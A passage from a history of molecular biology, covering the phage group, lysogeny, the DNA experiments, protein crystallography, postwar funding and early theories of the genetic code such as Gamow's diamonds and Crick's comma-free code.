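Still, the paper made bacteria attractive to geneticists. Evelyn Witkin, then a student, had never trained on anything smaller than flies. In *It Was Heaven*, an interview with Gitschier, she remembered presenting the paper to her class "jumping up and down with excitement", because bacteria multiply every 20 minutes and a billion fit into a test tube. She began working with bacteria that summer.

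### The agreement on seven phages

Until 1944 most phage researchers used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves. When two laboratories got different results, nobody could easily tell whether one had made a mistake or the viruses were different. Delbrück therefore negotiated a "phage treaty", under which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, that all infect strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages* counts this among the most important advances in phage biology, because laboratories could now compare results. Newcomers could also build on others' measurements without repeating them all.

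The seven phages were less varied than one might expect. *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution* notes that T2, T4 and T6 are such close relatives that researchers had reason to treat them as one biological entity. Finding the same result in all three was therefore closer to one test than three. More importantly, all seven phages multiply immediately and burst the cell, while many other phages have an alternative.

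In lysogeny, a phage's genes lie dormant in the bacterium, often as part of its chromosome, and the cell copies them along with its own whenever it divides. The cell seems healthy until, perhaps many generations later, the phage genes become active, the virus multiplies and the cell bursts. Since the 1920s bacteriologists had described cultures that went on releasing phages indefinitely, and Eugène and Elisabeth Wollman studied them at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in the 1930s. Delbrück doubted that lysogeny was real. A few free phages contaminating a culture could look much the same by infecting a few cells at a time, and he saw no sign of lysogeny in his own seven phages.

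André Lwoff, also at the Pasteur Institute, settled the matter in 1950 with *Bacillus megaterium*, a bacterium whose cells are large enough to handle individually. He and Antoinette Gutmann kept a single cell in a tiny drop of liquid under a microscope. Each time it divided, they moved a daughter cell to a fresh drop and tested the old liquid for phages. They followed one line through nineteen divisions without finding any free phage, but the descendants could still produce phages, so contamination could not be the explanation. Occasionally a cell burst spontaneously and released many phages together. Lwoff's group soon found that ultraviolet light made nearly all the cells in a culture burst this way.

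Biologists studying a dormant virus have to explain what keeps its genes switched off, a question that does not arise with a virus that always kills. François Jacob and Jacques Monod, colleagues of Lwoff, found that a protein called a repressor blocks these genes. They proposed the same arrangement for the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest milk sugar. This work opened the study of gene regulation, or how cells turn genes on and off, and did not grow out of research on the T phages.

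The narrow choice of phages also helped the earlier work. If Luria had used a phage capable of lysogeny, some of the surviving bacteria would have been cells in which the phage had gone dormant. Such cells are immune to further attack by the same phage and pass the immunity on, so the virus really would have induced a hereditary resistance, and the fluctuation test would have given an ambiguous result. Luria and Delbrück knew about this possibility. They looked for virus in their resistant strains, found none and classed the strains as non-lysogenic.

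The mistake was to infer from seven phages that lysogeny probably didn't happen in others. Researchers who agree on any set of test cases, including small neural networks, risk making the same mistake. The field recovered fairly quickly, in large part because a good laboratory in Paris was working on a different bacterium. According to Hayes, Lwoff had met the phage group at a 1946 symposium at Cold Spring Harbor, the Long Island laboratory where it gathered every summer. He found the group stimulating but didn't adopt its viruses.

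### DNA as the genetic material

The best early evidence about what genes consist of also came from outside the phage group. Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty of the Rockefeller Institute in New York published it in 1944. They worked on pneumococci, bacteria that cause pneumonia. Pneumococci have a smooth form with a sugary capsule and a rough form without one. An extract of dead smooth cells can turn living rough cells smooth, and their descendants stay smooth. Avery's group purified the active substance and found that it behaved like DNA. Enzymes that digest protein did not stop it from working, but an enzyme that digests DNA did.

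The phage researchers heard about this before publication. In 1943 Avery described the work in a long letter to his brother Roy, a microbiologist at Vanderbilt University. Delbrück was then teaching physics there, and Roy showed him the letter. Delbrück and Luria visited Avery and admired him, but they did not take up DNA. Hayes thinks they had understandable reasons. The effect seemed to concern a single trait in a single species. Most people regarded DNA as a "stupid" molecule that repeated the same four units and so could hardly carry complex information. And nobody could yet rule out that a trace of protein in the extract was causing the effect.

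In Hayes's view, though, the most cogent reason was that the problem looked like biochemistry. Luria later admitted that he and Delbrück had been "reacting negatively to biochemistry", probably in part unconsciously. They cared about how genes behaved and thought it mattered little whether genes were protein or nucleic acid. Zaritsky and Woldringh similarly write that Delbrück's circle and the chemists around Arthur Kornberg hardly exchanged information. The scientific doubts about Avery's result were reasonable in 1944, but they were reasons for further experiments. The phage group was well placed to do those experiments because a phage is about half protein and half nucleic acid.

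The growth curve counts only the phages that go into a cell and the phages that come out, so it could not show what happened in between. In a 1946 lecture Delbrück admitted that he had failed to find a way to count the phages inside a cell. A. H. Doermann, whom he had recruited at Vanderbilt, managed it between 1949 and 1952 by breaking infected cells open at intervals. For about the first 12 minutes he found no infectious phages, not even the one that had gone in. After that the number rose in a straight line. If whole phages had been copying themselves, the number should have started at one and kept doubling. It looked as if the phage came apart on entry and the cell then assembled new phages from parts.

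Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist, and his assistant Martha Chase found that most of a phage's DNA enters the cell, while most of its protein stays outside. Phage DNA contains phosphorus but no sulphur, and phage protein contains sulphur but almost no phosphorus. Hershey and Chase (1952), in *Independent functions of viral protein and nucleic acid in growth of bacteriophage*, labelled T2 phages with radioactive phosphorus or sulphur and let them infect bacteria. Then they spun the infected cells in a blender to tear off whatever was stuck to the outside. This removed 75% of the sulphur but only 15% of the phosphorus, and the cells could still produce phages. The new phages contained less than 1% of their parents' sulphur, but 30% or more of their phosphorus.

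The blender figures alone are weaker evidence than Avery's, since a quarter of the protein label stayed with the cells, but the figures for the offspring are more convincing. Hershey and Chase cautiously concluded that the protein probably has no function in the growth of phages inside the cell and that the DNA has some function. They had not determined whether any other sulphur-free material entered with the DNA, and they warned that "further chemical inferences should not be drawn".

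The result still persuaded phage researchers, although Hayes considers it the less rigorous of the two experiments. It came from a member of the group and used a virus they all knew. Opinion about DNA had also changed, because the biochemist Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four bases differ from species to species, which ruled out a simple repeating pattern. It is therefore hard to say how much of the eight-year delay was prejudice and how much was a sensible wait for better evidence, but Luria's account suggests that prejudice played a real part.

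In 1953 James Watson, Luria's former doctoral student, announced the double helix to Delbrück in a letter, and Delbrück told Bohr that it equalled Rutherford's discovery of the atomic nucleus. As late as 1949 Delbrück had suggested that gene copying might stand in a complementary relationship to quantum mechanics. In the double helix, however, the bases of the two strands pair through hydrogen bonds, a weak attraction that chemists already knew. Gunther Stent, another member of the group, thought the group's really important achievement was bringing new standards of experimental design and logic to microbial genetics.

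### The fungus *Phycomyces*

In about 1950 Delbrück decided that phage research was in good hands and began to leave the field. He looked for an equally simple organism in which to study perception, the process by which a living thing turns a stimulus such as light into a response. He tried a purple bacterium that swims towards light and then settled on *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose tall stalks grow towards light, against gravity, into the wind and away from nearby objects. The stalks can adapt to a ten-billion-fold range of brightness, about the same as the human eye.

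Delbrück repeated much of what had worked before. He gathered a group, mostly of physicists, organised summer workshops, measured responses precisely and looked for simple models. In 1956 he and Werner Reichardt published a mathematical model of how the stalk adapts to changes in brightness. The model influenced research on other senses, but according to Hayes, later work showed that it described *Phycomyces* adequately only when the stalk was adapting to the dark, within the normal range of brightness. The group also tried to identify the substance that absorbs the light. By the time Delbrück died in 1981, the evidence pointed to a flavin, a relative of vitamin B2, but nobody had established the exact compound or how its signal makes the stalk bend.

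The choice of organism explains some of this. A phage experiment takes a day or so, but the sexual cycle of *Phycomyces* takes several months. Its asexual spores contain many nuclei, so normal copies in the other nuclei can hide a mutation in one. A colleague whom Hayes cites thought that progress might have been quicker if the group had first developed the genetics and biochemistry of the fungus. Instead, the group concentrated on physiology, which led to "a lot of models unsupported by strong experimental evidence".

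The measurements were also less decisive. A bacterium either survives a phage or doesn't, so Luria could count colonies and reject a theory whose prediction was wrong by a factor of 200. A stalk bends smoothly, and several models may fit the resulting curve about equally well.

Findings about phages also had a better chance of applying elsewhere. All known organisms use essentially the same genetic chemistry, so what researchers learned about DNA in a virus applied to flies and people. There was less reason to expect the fungus *Phycomyces* to detect light by the same mechanism as an animal, and it doesn't permit the study of electrical signals, which most sensory physiologists considered essential. Delbrück acknowledged this and hoped that the earlier stages would be similar. He had made the same kind of bet in 1938 with little more evidence, so the success with phages was partly luck.

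Hayes points out in Delbrück's defence that nobody had explained the basic mechanism of perception in other organisms by then either. Perception may have been a harder problem. But the strategy of studying behaviour in a very simple organism worked elsewhere. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler began to study how *E. coli* swims towards food. He collected mutants that swam normally but did not respond to particular substances, and used them to show that the bacterium has specific receptors for what it senses. By then biologists knew the genetics of *E. coli* better than that of any other organism, thanks in part to the phage group.

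## Instruments, funding and institutions, 1932 to 1974

The phage group worked mostly with glassware, bacteria and arithmetic. During the same years other researchers, many of them in Britain, were trying to locate the atoms in the large molecules of living things. They needed costly equipment and took more than twenty years to determine the structure of a single protein.

### From X-ray spots to a molecule

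In 1912 physicists in Munich passed X-rays through a crystal and got a pattern of spots. Lawrence Bragg, then a student at Cambridge, worked out why. A crystal contains parallel layers of atoms, a distance d apart. Waves that reflect off neighbouring layers travel different distances, and they reinforce each other only when the difference is a whole number n of wavelengths λ:

nλ = 2d sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. The angle of each spot therefore gives a spacing between atoms. X-rays work because their wavelengths are close to those spacings, while those of visible light are thousands of times longer. Bragg and his father soon used the method to work out how the atoms in common salt are arranged.

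A protein is much harder because it has thousands of atoms in no obvious order. Each spot corresponds to a regular wave of electron density running through the crystal, and adding up all the waves gives a map of where the atoms are. Along one direction, the sum is

ρ(x) = Σ F_h cos(2πhx − φ_h)

where x is the position within one repeat of the crystal and h numbers the waves. F_h is the strength of a wave, which the researcher gets from the brightness of its spot. The phase φ_h says where the crests of the wave fall, and the photograph doesn't record it. Without the phases, a vast number of different arrangements fit the same spots. The biologist Sydney Brenner, whom Scientific American quotes, used this as his example of an inverse problem, in which one works backwards from observations to whatever produced them. He warned that such problems are soluble only under very specific conditions.

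Bragg could guess the arrangement of atoms in salt and check it, but nobody could guess the arrangement in a protein. In 1934 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal and the chemist Dorothy Crowfoot, later Hodgkin, took the first good X-ray photographs of a protein crystal, the digestive enzyme pepsin. They kept the crystal wet because protein crystals lose their order as they dry. The sharp spots in the photographs showed that every molecule of pepsin has the same definite structure, which many chemists had doubted.

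Max Perutz, a chemist from Vienna, joined Bernal in Cambridge in 1936 and chose to study haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Bragg took over the Cavendish Laboratory, the university's physics department, in 1938 and supported Perutz. The war interrupted the work. Chisholm recounts that the British interned Perutz in Canada as an enemy alien, then released him and assigned him to a plan to turn icebergs into airfields. After the war John Kendrew, another chemist, joined Perutz and studied myoglobin, a muscle protein about a quarter the size of haemoglobin.

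For years they tried to manage without the phases by assuming that proteins were fairly regular. Perutz pictured haemoglobin as a stack of parallel rods, until Francis Crick, a new research student in the group, argued in 1951 that the data didn't support this. In 1950 Bragg, Kendrew and Perutz had published a list of ways a protein chain might coil, but none was right because they had allowed the chain to twist at a bond that is rigid. Linus Pauling, who knew more chemistry, found the correct coil by building models. According to de Chadarevian's *Designs for Life* (2002), Perutz later said he might have learned about the bond from Pauling if he had visited America in 1948. The Medical Research Council (MRC), the government body that paid him, had refused to let him take a travelling fellowship because it expected Americans to come to Britain.

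Perutz found a way to get the phases in 1953. He attached mercury atoms to the haemoglobin molecules without disturbing the crystal, and compared the spots with and without mercury. For each spot, the two waves combine according to

F_PH² = F_P² + F_H² + 2F_P F_H cos(φ_P − φ_H)

where P stands for the protein, H for the heavy atoms and PH for both together. The brightness of the spots gives F_P and F_PH. There are so few heavy atoms that the researcher can locate them, which gives F_H and φ_H. That leaves only the protein's phase, φ_P. If F_P is 100, F_H is 20 and F_PH is 110, for example, the cosine is 0.425, so φ_P differs from φ_H by 65 degrees in one direction or the other. A second heavy atom at a different place shows which.

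Kendrew's group used this method in 1957 to make a rough map of myoglobin from 400 spots, with detail down to about 0.6 nanometres. Making the detail three times finer in all three dimensions takes about 3³ = 27 times as many spots, so the 1959 map, at 0.2 nanometres, needed nearly 10,000. The group did the calculations on Cambridge's experimental electronic computers. De Chadarevian notes that women did much of the machine operation, contouring and drawing. Women had been prominent in early protein crystallography, but few new ones joined the field after the war.

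The myoglobin chain was folded with almost none of the regularity that Kendrew and his colleagues had expected. Other physical scientists had also expected too much regularity. Olby describes how the chemist Theodor Svedberg inferred from his ultracentrifuge, which spins molecules to find their weights, that all proteins were built from standard units. William Astbury, who took X-ray photographs of wool and other fibres at Leeds, looked for amino acids that repeated at fixed intervals. He also noticed that the units of DNA were about as far apart as those of a protein chain, and suspected that this match, which is a coincidence, was the key to how genes copy themselves.

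### The photographs of DNA

Maurice Wilkins worked on DNA at King's College London, in a biophysics unit that the MRC had set up in 1947 under the physicist John Randall. Rosalind Franklin joined the unit in 1951, after using X-rays to study coal in Paris. She found that DNA fibres take two forms, depending on how wet they are. The wetter form produced a cross-shaped X-ray pattern.

Crick had just helped to work out what pattern a helix of any shape should produce, so he could read measurements from X-ray photographs. One turn of the helix was 3.4 nanometres long and neighbouring bases were 0.34 nanometres apart, so there were ten bases per turn. Crick concluded from the crystal symmetry Franklin had reported that the two chains run in opposite directions. He and James Watson got these data without asking Franklin. Wilkins showed Watson one of the photographs, and Perutz passed on an MRC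 report that contained her measurements.

Watson and Crick needed chemistry to work out how the bases pair up, because the X-rays didn't show it. The chemistry included Chargaff's finding about the proportions of the bases and a colleague's warning that the textbooks drew some bases in the wrong form. X-rays were indispensable but not enough, as they had been for the protein coil that Pauling worked out two years earlier.

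### Warren Weaver and the Rockefeller Foundation

Much of the early money for this kind of work came from the Rockefeller Foundation. Warren Weaver, a mathematician, took charge of its natural sciences programme in 1932 and directed it towards physical and chemical methods in biology. In 1938 he called this research "molecular biology", the first use of the term for a broad research programme. Olby describes Weaver's idea of the field as dominated by instruments. Weaver thought new tools were revealing ever smaller details of living things, and he said nothing about new laws of physics.

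The Foundation paid for people as well as equipment. It gave Delbrück the fellowship that took him to Caltech in 1937, and it supported Perutz until the end of the war. Afterwards it helped fund Lwoff's laboratory in Paris, where he settled the question of lysogeny. American grants also mattered in Britain because the government restricted the foreign currency that laboratories needed to buy apparatus abroad.

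Historians used to treat Weaver's programme as decisive in the founding of molecular biology. De Chadarevian thinks this underrates what governments did after the war, when new laboratories, posts and journals turned scattered projects into a field. Both views seem partly right. Perutz had very little to show for his first decade and a half, and a patron who insisted on quick results would have dropped him. But the Foundation stopped supporting him directly once the war ended, and public money paid for the rest of the work.

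### After the bomb

Radar and the atomic bomb greatly raised the standing of physicists and the budgets for science. In Britain, according to de Chadarevian, the civil science budget was still growing by an average of 13.5% a year in real terms in the early and mid-1960s. Biophysics benefited because a "physics of life" offered a peaceful use for wartime techniques. The field included research on radiation damage, nerves and muscles, and the structure of molecules. Its main patron was the Medical Research Council (MRC), which in 1947 set up Randall's unit, a two-man unit for Perutz and Kendrew, and a third at the atomic research station at Harwell.

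Bomb technology also supplied biologists with radioactive isotopes like those Hershey and Chase used. These isotopes behave chemically like ordinary atoms but can be tracked by their radiation. The US Atomic Energy Commission had sent out nearly 64,000 shipments of radioactive material by 1955, according to Creager's *Life Atomic* (2013).

Some physicists changed fields because of the bomb. Leo Szilard had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1945 he tried to persuade the US government to demonstrate the bomb to Japan before using it on people. Scientific American describes him as partly disgusted by what had become of physics. He also switched because he thought a discovery took a year in physics but only a day in biology.

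Szilard took the phage course at Cold Spring Harbor in 1947. With the chemist Aaron Novick he then built the chemostat, a vessel into which fresh nutrient drips while the same volume of culture overflows. If the bacteria grow at a rate μ and the flow washes out a fraction D of them per hour, their number N changes as

dN/dt = (μ − D)N

As the bacteria in a chemostat multiply, they use up the nutrient and grow more slowly, until their growth rate matches the rate at which fresh medium dilutes the culture. The experimenter can therefore set the growth rate by adjusting the flow of medium. Novick and Szilard found that mutants resistant to one phage appeared at the same rate per hour whether the bacteria divided quickly or slowly, which was surprising if mutations happen only when genes are copied. The device's simple design reflected Szilard's engineering approach, and microbiologists still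 use it.

Unease about the bomb is hard to separate from physicists' other motives. Gratzer writes that many were simply tired after years of war work and wanted a new outlet. Institutions also had motives. *The Logic of Life, the Creation of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (Cozzoli, 2023) cites the historian Bruno Strasser's view that biophysics appealed partly because it might repair the image of physics after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

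In *The Midcentury Biophysics Bubble* (1997), the historian Nicolas Rasmussen called the American boom a bubble, a term that implies money and expectations ran ahead of results. De Chadarevian finds much the same pattern in Britain. She notes that much of what people later called molecular biology, including the work on DNA, was called biophysics at the time. By 1957 the name was losing its appeal. Perutz and Kendrew's unit became the Unit for Molecular Biology, and Kendrew changed the title of a planned *Journal of Molecular Biophysics* to *Journal of Molecular Biology*.

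Rasmussen also challenged the idea that physicists had invaded biology, arguing that biologists brought physics in as much as physicists pushed their way in. Grote, Onaga and colleagues (2021) find this argument persuasive in *The molecular vista*. Records from individual laboratories support it. Carnegie Science reports that by 1939 biological experiments took up about half the time on a new particle accelerator at its laboratory in Washington. At the University of Michigan, bacteriologists acquired an electron microscope in the early 1940s, on condition that the physics department install and run it. The physicist Richard Crane then asked a colleague, Robley Williams, to coat the specimens with a thin layer of metal. Michigan Physics' *Development of Biophysics at Michigan* describes the result as striking because the bacteria and viruses suddenly looked three-dimensional.

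### How a style of research spread

Delbrück started the phage course in the summer of 1945, and it ran for about a quarter of a century. In a few weeks, newcomers learned to count plaques and measure growth curves, using the viruses that the group had agreed on. The course suited physicists because it assumed little biology. Seymour Benzer, who had researched semiconductors, took it in 1948 and went on to map the inside of a gene. The course also gave people from different universities the same methods and the same idea of a good experiment. Some AI safety fellowships now have a similar purpose.

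In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), the sociologist Nicholas Mullins used the phage group to study how specialties form. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* summarises the model he developed from it. A small group gathers around a research programme, its students succeed in their own right, and the group outgrows its original institution and disperses. Most such groups fail, so the phage group is an unusual case, and other groups could copy its summer school without getting its results.

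In Britain, the style spread through a single laboratory. The Cambridge unit moved into its own four-storey building in 1962, the year Perutz, Kendrew, Watson, Crick and Wilkins won Nobel Prizes. Young Americans came on fellowships, whose number rose sharply after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. Most returned to good jobs at home and took the laboratory's habits with them. The laboratory did less for British universities, and by the mid-1970s officials were beginning to worry that it had failed to establish the subject there.

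European biologists looked to physics for a way to organise themselves. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had opened in 1954 because no single European country could afford the largest accelerators. In 1964 biologists founded the European Molecular Biology Organization, and in April 1967 they met at CERN to discuss a shared laboratory of their own. CERN's director told them that only 15% of the 800 or so researchers there were permanent staff and the rest belonged to institutions in their own countries. François Jacob liked this arrangement. He hoped a European biology laboratory would share costly equipment in the same way and stop so many biologists from leaving for the United States.

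Jacob later acknowledged that the comparison with CERN was weak in one respect. Biologists didn't need a giant machine, so they had less reason to pool their money. The historian John Krige, whom Cozzoli follows, argues that most of them wanted to strengthen research in their own countries first. Britain also resisted long-term commitments while France was keeping it out of the European Economic Community. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory was founded only in 1974, the year after Britain joined the Community, with Kendrew as its first director.

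### The dispute over credit

Participants wrote the first histories of molecular biology. In 1966 Delbrück's friends and students published *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology* for his sixtieth birthday. Gunther Stent, one of its editors, claimed that the field had grown mainly from the phage group, and Kendrew replied that it had also grown from British work on structure. The discovery of the double helix fits Kendrew's account, since Watson came from the phage group and Crick from the structural one. Olby notes that this account is also flattering to physicists, because physicists led both groups, Delbrück the first and Bragg the second.

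Strasser found that biologists in several countries included accounts of their field's origins in the documents they sent to funding agencies. De Chadarevian adds that the double helix attracted far less attention in the 1950s than it does today and played only a minor part in the negotiations over the Cambridge laboratory's future. Hardly anyone took care of the original model, and only a few pieces of it survive.

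Evelyn Fox Keller, who had trained as a physicist, argued in *Physics and the emergence of molecular biology* (1990) that physics gave biologists authority as well as ideas. Biologists could gain some of the prestige of the people who had built the atomic bomb by talking like physicists. This would explain why the physicists' role was increasingly exaggerated as the story was retold, and why physicists without notable results in biology still mattered to the field.

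Lily Kay and Pnina Abir-Am studied the power of funders. Kay argued that the Rockefeller Foundation backed the study of molecules as part of a wider social programme to understand, and eventually control, human behaviour. Abir-Am thought that the Foundation had overrated instruments, and that molecular biology succeeded because of biological thinking. Her second claim is hard to reconcile with the protein structures, but it fits the fluctuation test, which needed no special equipment.

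In 1968 a committee under Kendrew called for more money for molecular biology. Members of the Biochemical Society protested, and a panel under the biochemist Hans Krebs replied that molecular biology was very much part of biochemistry. Erwin Chargaff joked that molecular biologists practised biochemistry without a licence. Greslehner (2023), in *"Molecular Biology"—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?*, quotes the philosopher Richard Burian, who considers the joke partly right and partly wrong. He thinks that a large stock of techniques holds the field together, and that the field is "less like Newtonian mechanics than it is like auto mechanics".

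Grote and colleagues go further and call the emphasis on physicists partisan. They point out that even Stent, from the phage group, was a chemist of some sort, and that at least as many newcomers to biology came from chemistry as from physics. Wyatt (1972), describing the accepted view in *When does Information become Knowledge?*, dated the beginning of molecular biology to Avery's 1944 paper on DNA, which owed nothing to physicists.

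### Molecular biology without the physicists

Some of the discoveries had more than one route to them, most clearly the role of DNA. The evidence for it included Avery's experiment and Chargaff's measurements. Biochemists also reasoned that if genes are made of DNA, sperm and egg cells should contain half as much of it as body cells, since they have half the chromosomes. Researchers confirmed this in 1948, and Olby reports that by 1950 they had found several more parallels between DNA and genes. Biologists would probably have accepted DNA as the genetic material during the 1950s even if Delbrück had stayed in physics.

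The double helix would probably not have taken much longer to discover without Crick, either. Pauling published a structure for DNA early in 1953, although it had three chains and was wrong, and Franklin's notebooks show that she was getting close. Both of them relied on X-ray photographs, and without crystallography the discovery might have taken many years.

Biochemists on their own might have been slower to see that genes specify the order of the amino acids in a protein. Most of them took little interest in genes and thought that sets of enzymes put each amino acid in its place. In 1953 the biochemists Peter Campbell and Thomas Work dismissed the rival idea that a gene acts as a template, arguing that a gene was "essentially an abstract idea". But evidence could change biochemists' minds. Mahlon Hoagland and Paul Zamecnik, who did much of the laboratory work that established how cells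 make proteins, had at first supported the enzyme theory.

Physics was hardest to replace in the work on protein structures, because no method other than X-ray crystallography could have located the atoms of myoglobin in the 1950s. Once the method existed, though, chemists did most of the work. Bragg was probably the physicist who mattered most to them after the war. He had invented much of the method, and he gave Perutz and Kendrew room in a physics department for years before they had a structure to show him.

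## Theories of the genetic code against experiment, 1953 to 1966

The double helix gave a chemical form to the code-script that Schrödinger had imagined, because its four bases (A, C, G and T) can follow one another in any order along a strand. But the structure didn't explain how a cell uses that order to build a protein. Proteins contain twenty kinds of amino acid. Single bases could specify only four of these, and pairs only 4 × 4 = 16, while groups of three give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The coding problem was to work out how many bases stand for one amino acid, how the cell finds where each group begins, and which groups stand for which amino acids.

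George Gamow, a Russian-born physicist known for his work on the Big Bang, was the first to pose the problem in this abstract form. He wrote to Watson and Crick, who had never met him, soon after reading their 1953 papers. Searls (2010) recounts in *The Roots of Bioinformatics* that Gamow's biochemistry was naive, and that his first list of the twenty amino acids included some wrong ones and omitted some that belonged. Watson and Crick responded by drawing up a better list that summer, which became the standard.

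### Gamow's diamonds

Gamow published his solution in 1954. He supposed that amino acids fit directly into diamond-shaped holes along the DNA molecule. Each hole has one base at the top, one at the bottom, and a pair of bases across the middle. A pairs only with T and C only with G, so there are two kinds of middle pair if mirror images count as the same. If turning a hole upside down also makes no difference, the top and bottom bases can combine in ten ways: four with the same base twice and six with two different bases. That makes 2 × 10 = 20 kinds of hole, one for each amino acid.

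Either base of the middle pair determines the other, so three bases are enough to define a hole. Neighbouring holes share two of these three, so the code is overlapping. In the sequence ACGT, for example, ACG would specify the first amino acid and CGT the second. Only the last letter of the next triplet can vary, so only four triplets can follow any given one. Some amino acids could therefore never be neighbours in a protein.

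This consequence made the theory easy to test. The biochemist Frederick Sanger had worked out the full order of the amino acids in insulin, and Crick, in *On Protein Synthesis*, noted that insulin alone was enough to disprove Gamow's code. A different assignment of triplets to amino acids might still have worked, but there were far too many to check. In Web of Stories' *Overlapping triplet code*, a filmed interview, Sydney Brenner recalled a computer specialist's estimate that checking them all would have required starting 2,000 years earlier with a computer a million times more powerful.

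Brenner found a way to test all overlapping triplet codes at once. In any such code, two neighbouring amino acids depend on only four bases. Four bases in a row have 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences, but twenty amino acids can form 20² = 400 pairs, so at least 144 pairs could never occur. Biochemists hadn't yet sequenced enough protein to show that all 400 occur, so Brenner first argued statistically that the known pairs looked like a sample from the full set.

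In 1957 Brenner published a proof that ruled out every overlapping triplet code, using a few lines of arithmetic and other people's measurements. The proof didn't rely on the missing pairs. Only four triplets can follow any given triplet in such a code, so an amino acid with nine different successors in known proteins must have at least three triplets. Brenner added up the minimum for all the amino acids, and the total was more than the 64 triplets available.

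### The RNA Tie Club

Gamow also founded the RNA Tie Club, a group of twenty scientists who worked on the problem. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957*, each member received a tie embroidered with the symbol of one amino acid, and the club never met. Its members sent each other informal notes instead.

Crick's note of January 1955 contained the best prediction of the period. He doubted that a nucleic acid could form twenty holes shaped to fit the amino acids, because its bases mainly offer places for hydrogen bonds. He proposed instead that a small adaptor molecule carries each amino acid and binds at the right place by pairing with the bases there. The adaptors would pair with RNA, which has the base U where DNA has T. Cells make most of their proteins outside the nucleus, but nearly all their DNA is inside it, so they probably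 needed an RNA copy of the gene.

Hoagland and Zamecnik, the biochemists who had once favoured the enzyme theory, soon found RNA molecules with amino acids attached. These were the adaptors, now called transfer RNA. The National Library of Medicine history slightly overstates the match when it describes them as just what Crick had predicted. He had expected an adaptor with perhaps three bases, and he argued at first that the newly found RNA was too long to do the job. Still, Fry (2022), in *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA*, calls the hypothesis exceptional, since most attempts to predict how complex biological systems work have failed. Crick had reasoned from what bases can bind to, and he used the number twenty only to set how many adaptors he needed.

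Other people tried to deduce the code itself. The physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the hydrogen bomb, suggested that each amino acid depends on two bases and on the amino acid before it. Leo Szilard had a scheme too. Gamow and the biologist Martynas Yčas ran simulations for hundreds of hours on a computer built for weapons research at Los Alamos. *'Genetic Coding' Reconsidered* (Stegmann, 2015) lists sixteen schemes from 1953 to 1958 that were called codes, none of which was correct.

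In 1955 Gamow and Yčas proposed the combination code, in which triplets don't overlap and the order of the bases within a triplet doesn't matter, so AAC, ACA and CAA would all stand for the same amino acid. There are four combinations with one kind of base, twelve with two kinds and four with three kinds, which again makes twenty. Crick thought the physical assumptions behind the code implausible.

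### A code without commas

If triplets don't overlap, the cell has to group the bases correctly. The sequence ACGUCA could be ACG followed by UCA, but a cell that started one base late would read CGU first. Nothing in the molecule's regular backbone marks where a triplet begins. Crick, the theoretical chemist Leslie Orgel and their colleague John Griffith looked for a code in which wrongly grouped triplets never stand for an amino acid, so that the cell would need no "commas" to separate the triplets. They set out the argument in a note for the Tie Club, *Comma-less Codes* (Crick, Griffith and Orgel, 1956), and published it the following year.

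"Codes Without Commas" assumed that some triplets stand for an amino acid and the rest are nonsense, and that amino acids can occur in any order. AAA then has to be nonsense. If it stood for an amino acid, two of that amino acid in a row would give AAAAAA, and a cell could wrongly read AAA starting at the second or third letter. The same goes for CCC, GGG and UUU, which leaves 60 of the 64 triplets.

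These 60 triplets fall into 20 sets of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, in which moving the first letter of one triplet to the end gives the next. If ACG stands for an amino acid, two in a row give ACGACG, which contains CGA and GAC out of position, so both must be nonsense. At most one triplet from each set can make sense, so the code can specify at most 20 amino acids.

The note also gives a code of this kind that reaches the limit. With the bases in alphabetical order (A, C, G, U), a triplet makes sense if its second letter comes later than its first and its third letter comes no later than its second. There are 1 × 2 = 2 such triplets with C in the middle, 2 × 3 = 6 with G, and 3 × 4 = 12 with U, for a total of 20.

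No false triplet makes sense. For any two allowed triplets side by side, xyz and uvw, the false triplets are yzu and zuv. Triplet yzu fails because its second letter, z, comes no later than its first, y, and zuv fails because its third letter, v, comes later than its second, u.

This theory was much more attractive than Gamow's. It explained both why there are twenty amino acids and how the cell keeps its place when reading the sequence, and it allowed every sequence of amino acids, as the evidence seemed to require. It had no adjustable number that its inventors could have set to get the right answer. Brenner, interviewed in *On Francis Crick, the genetic code, and a clever kid* (Goldstein, 2018), remembered the reasoning of the time: if a scheme gives twenty, "there has to be something in it".

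But by then three incompatible theories had given twenty. The mathematics blog God Plays Dice (2008) points out that the number arises in different ways in the combination code and the comma-free code. For n kinds of base, the number of amino acids is

combination code: n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6

comma-free code: (n³ − n)/3

Counting Gamow's diamonds the same way gives n²(n + 1)/4. The three formulas agree when n is four, but generally not for other values of n.

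| Kinds of base | Diamond code | Combination code | Comma-free code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 63 | 56 | 70 |

So no experiment was needed to show that at least two of the three matches were coincidences. The theorists also knew the answer in advance and lost interest in schemes that missed it, so a match was less impressive than a successful prediction would have been.

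A comma-free code would also be vulnerable to mutations. In the one above, 80 of the 180 possible single-letter changes to meaningful triplets produce nonsense, which would usually ruin the protein. In the real code, only about one mutation in twenty creates a new stop signal, according to *Evolution and multilevel optimization of the genetic code* (2007).

The cell could also keep its place more simply, by starting at one end and counting off the bases in threes. Crick and colleagues mentioned this possibility in their note, but they had no evidence for or against it, so they developed the other one. They wrote that the result might have some biological importance and "in any case it makes a nice problem". Two years later Crick still couldn't decide whether it was "complete nonsense" or "the heart of the matter". He added that most biochemists disliked constructing theories without adequate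 facts, whereas cosmologists seemed to lack such inhibitions.

### A chain of U's

Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei were biochemists at the US National Institutes of Health, outside the Tie Club's circle. They broke open *E. coli* cells, whose contents could still make protein in a test tube, and added artificial RNA to see what protein it would produce.

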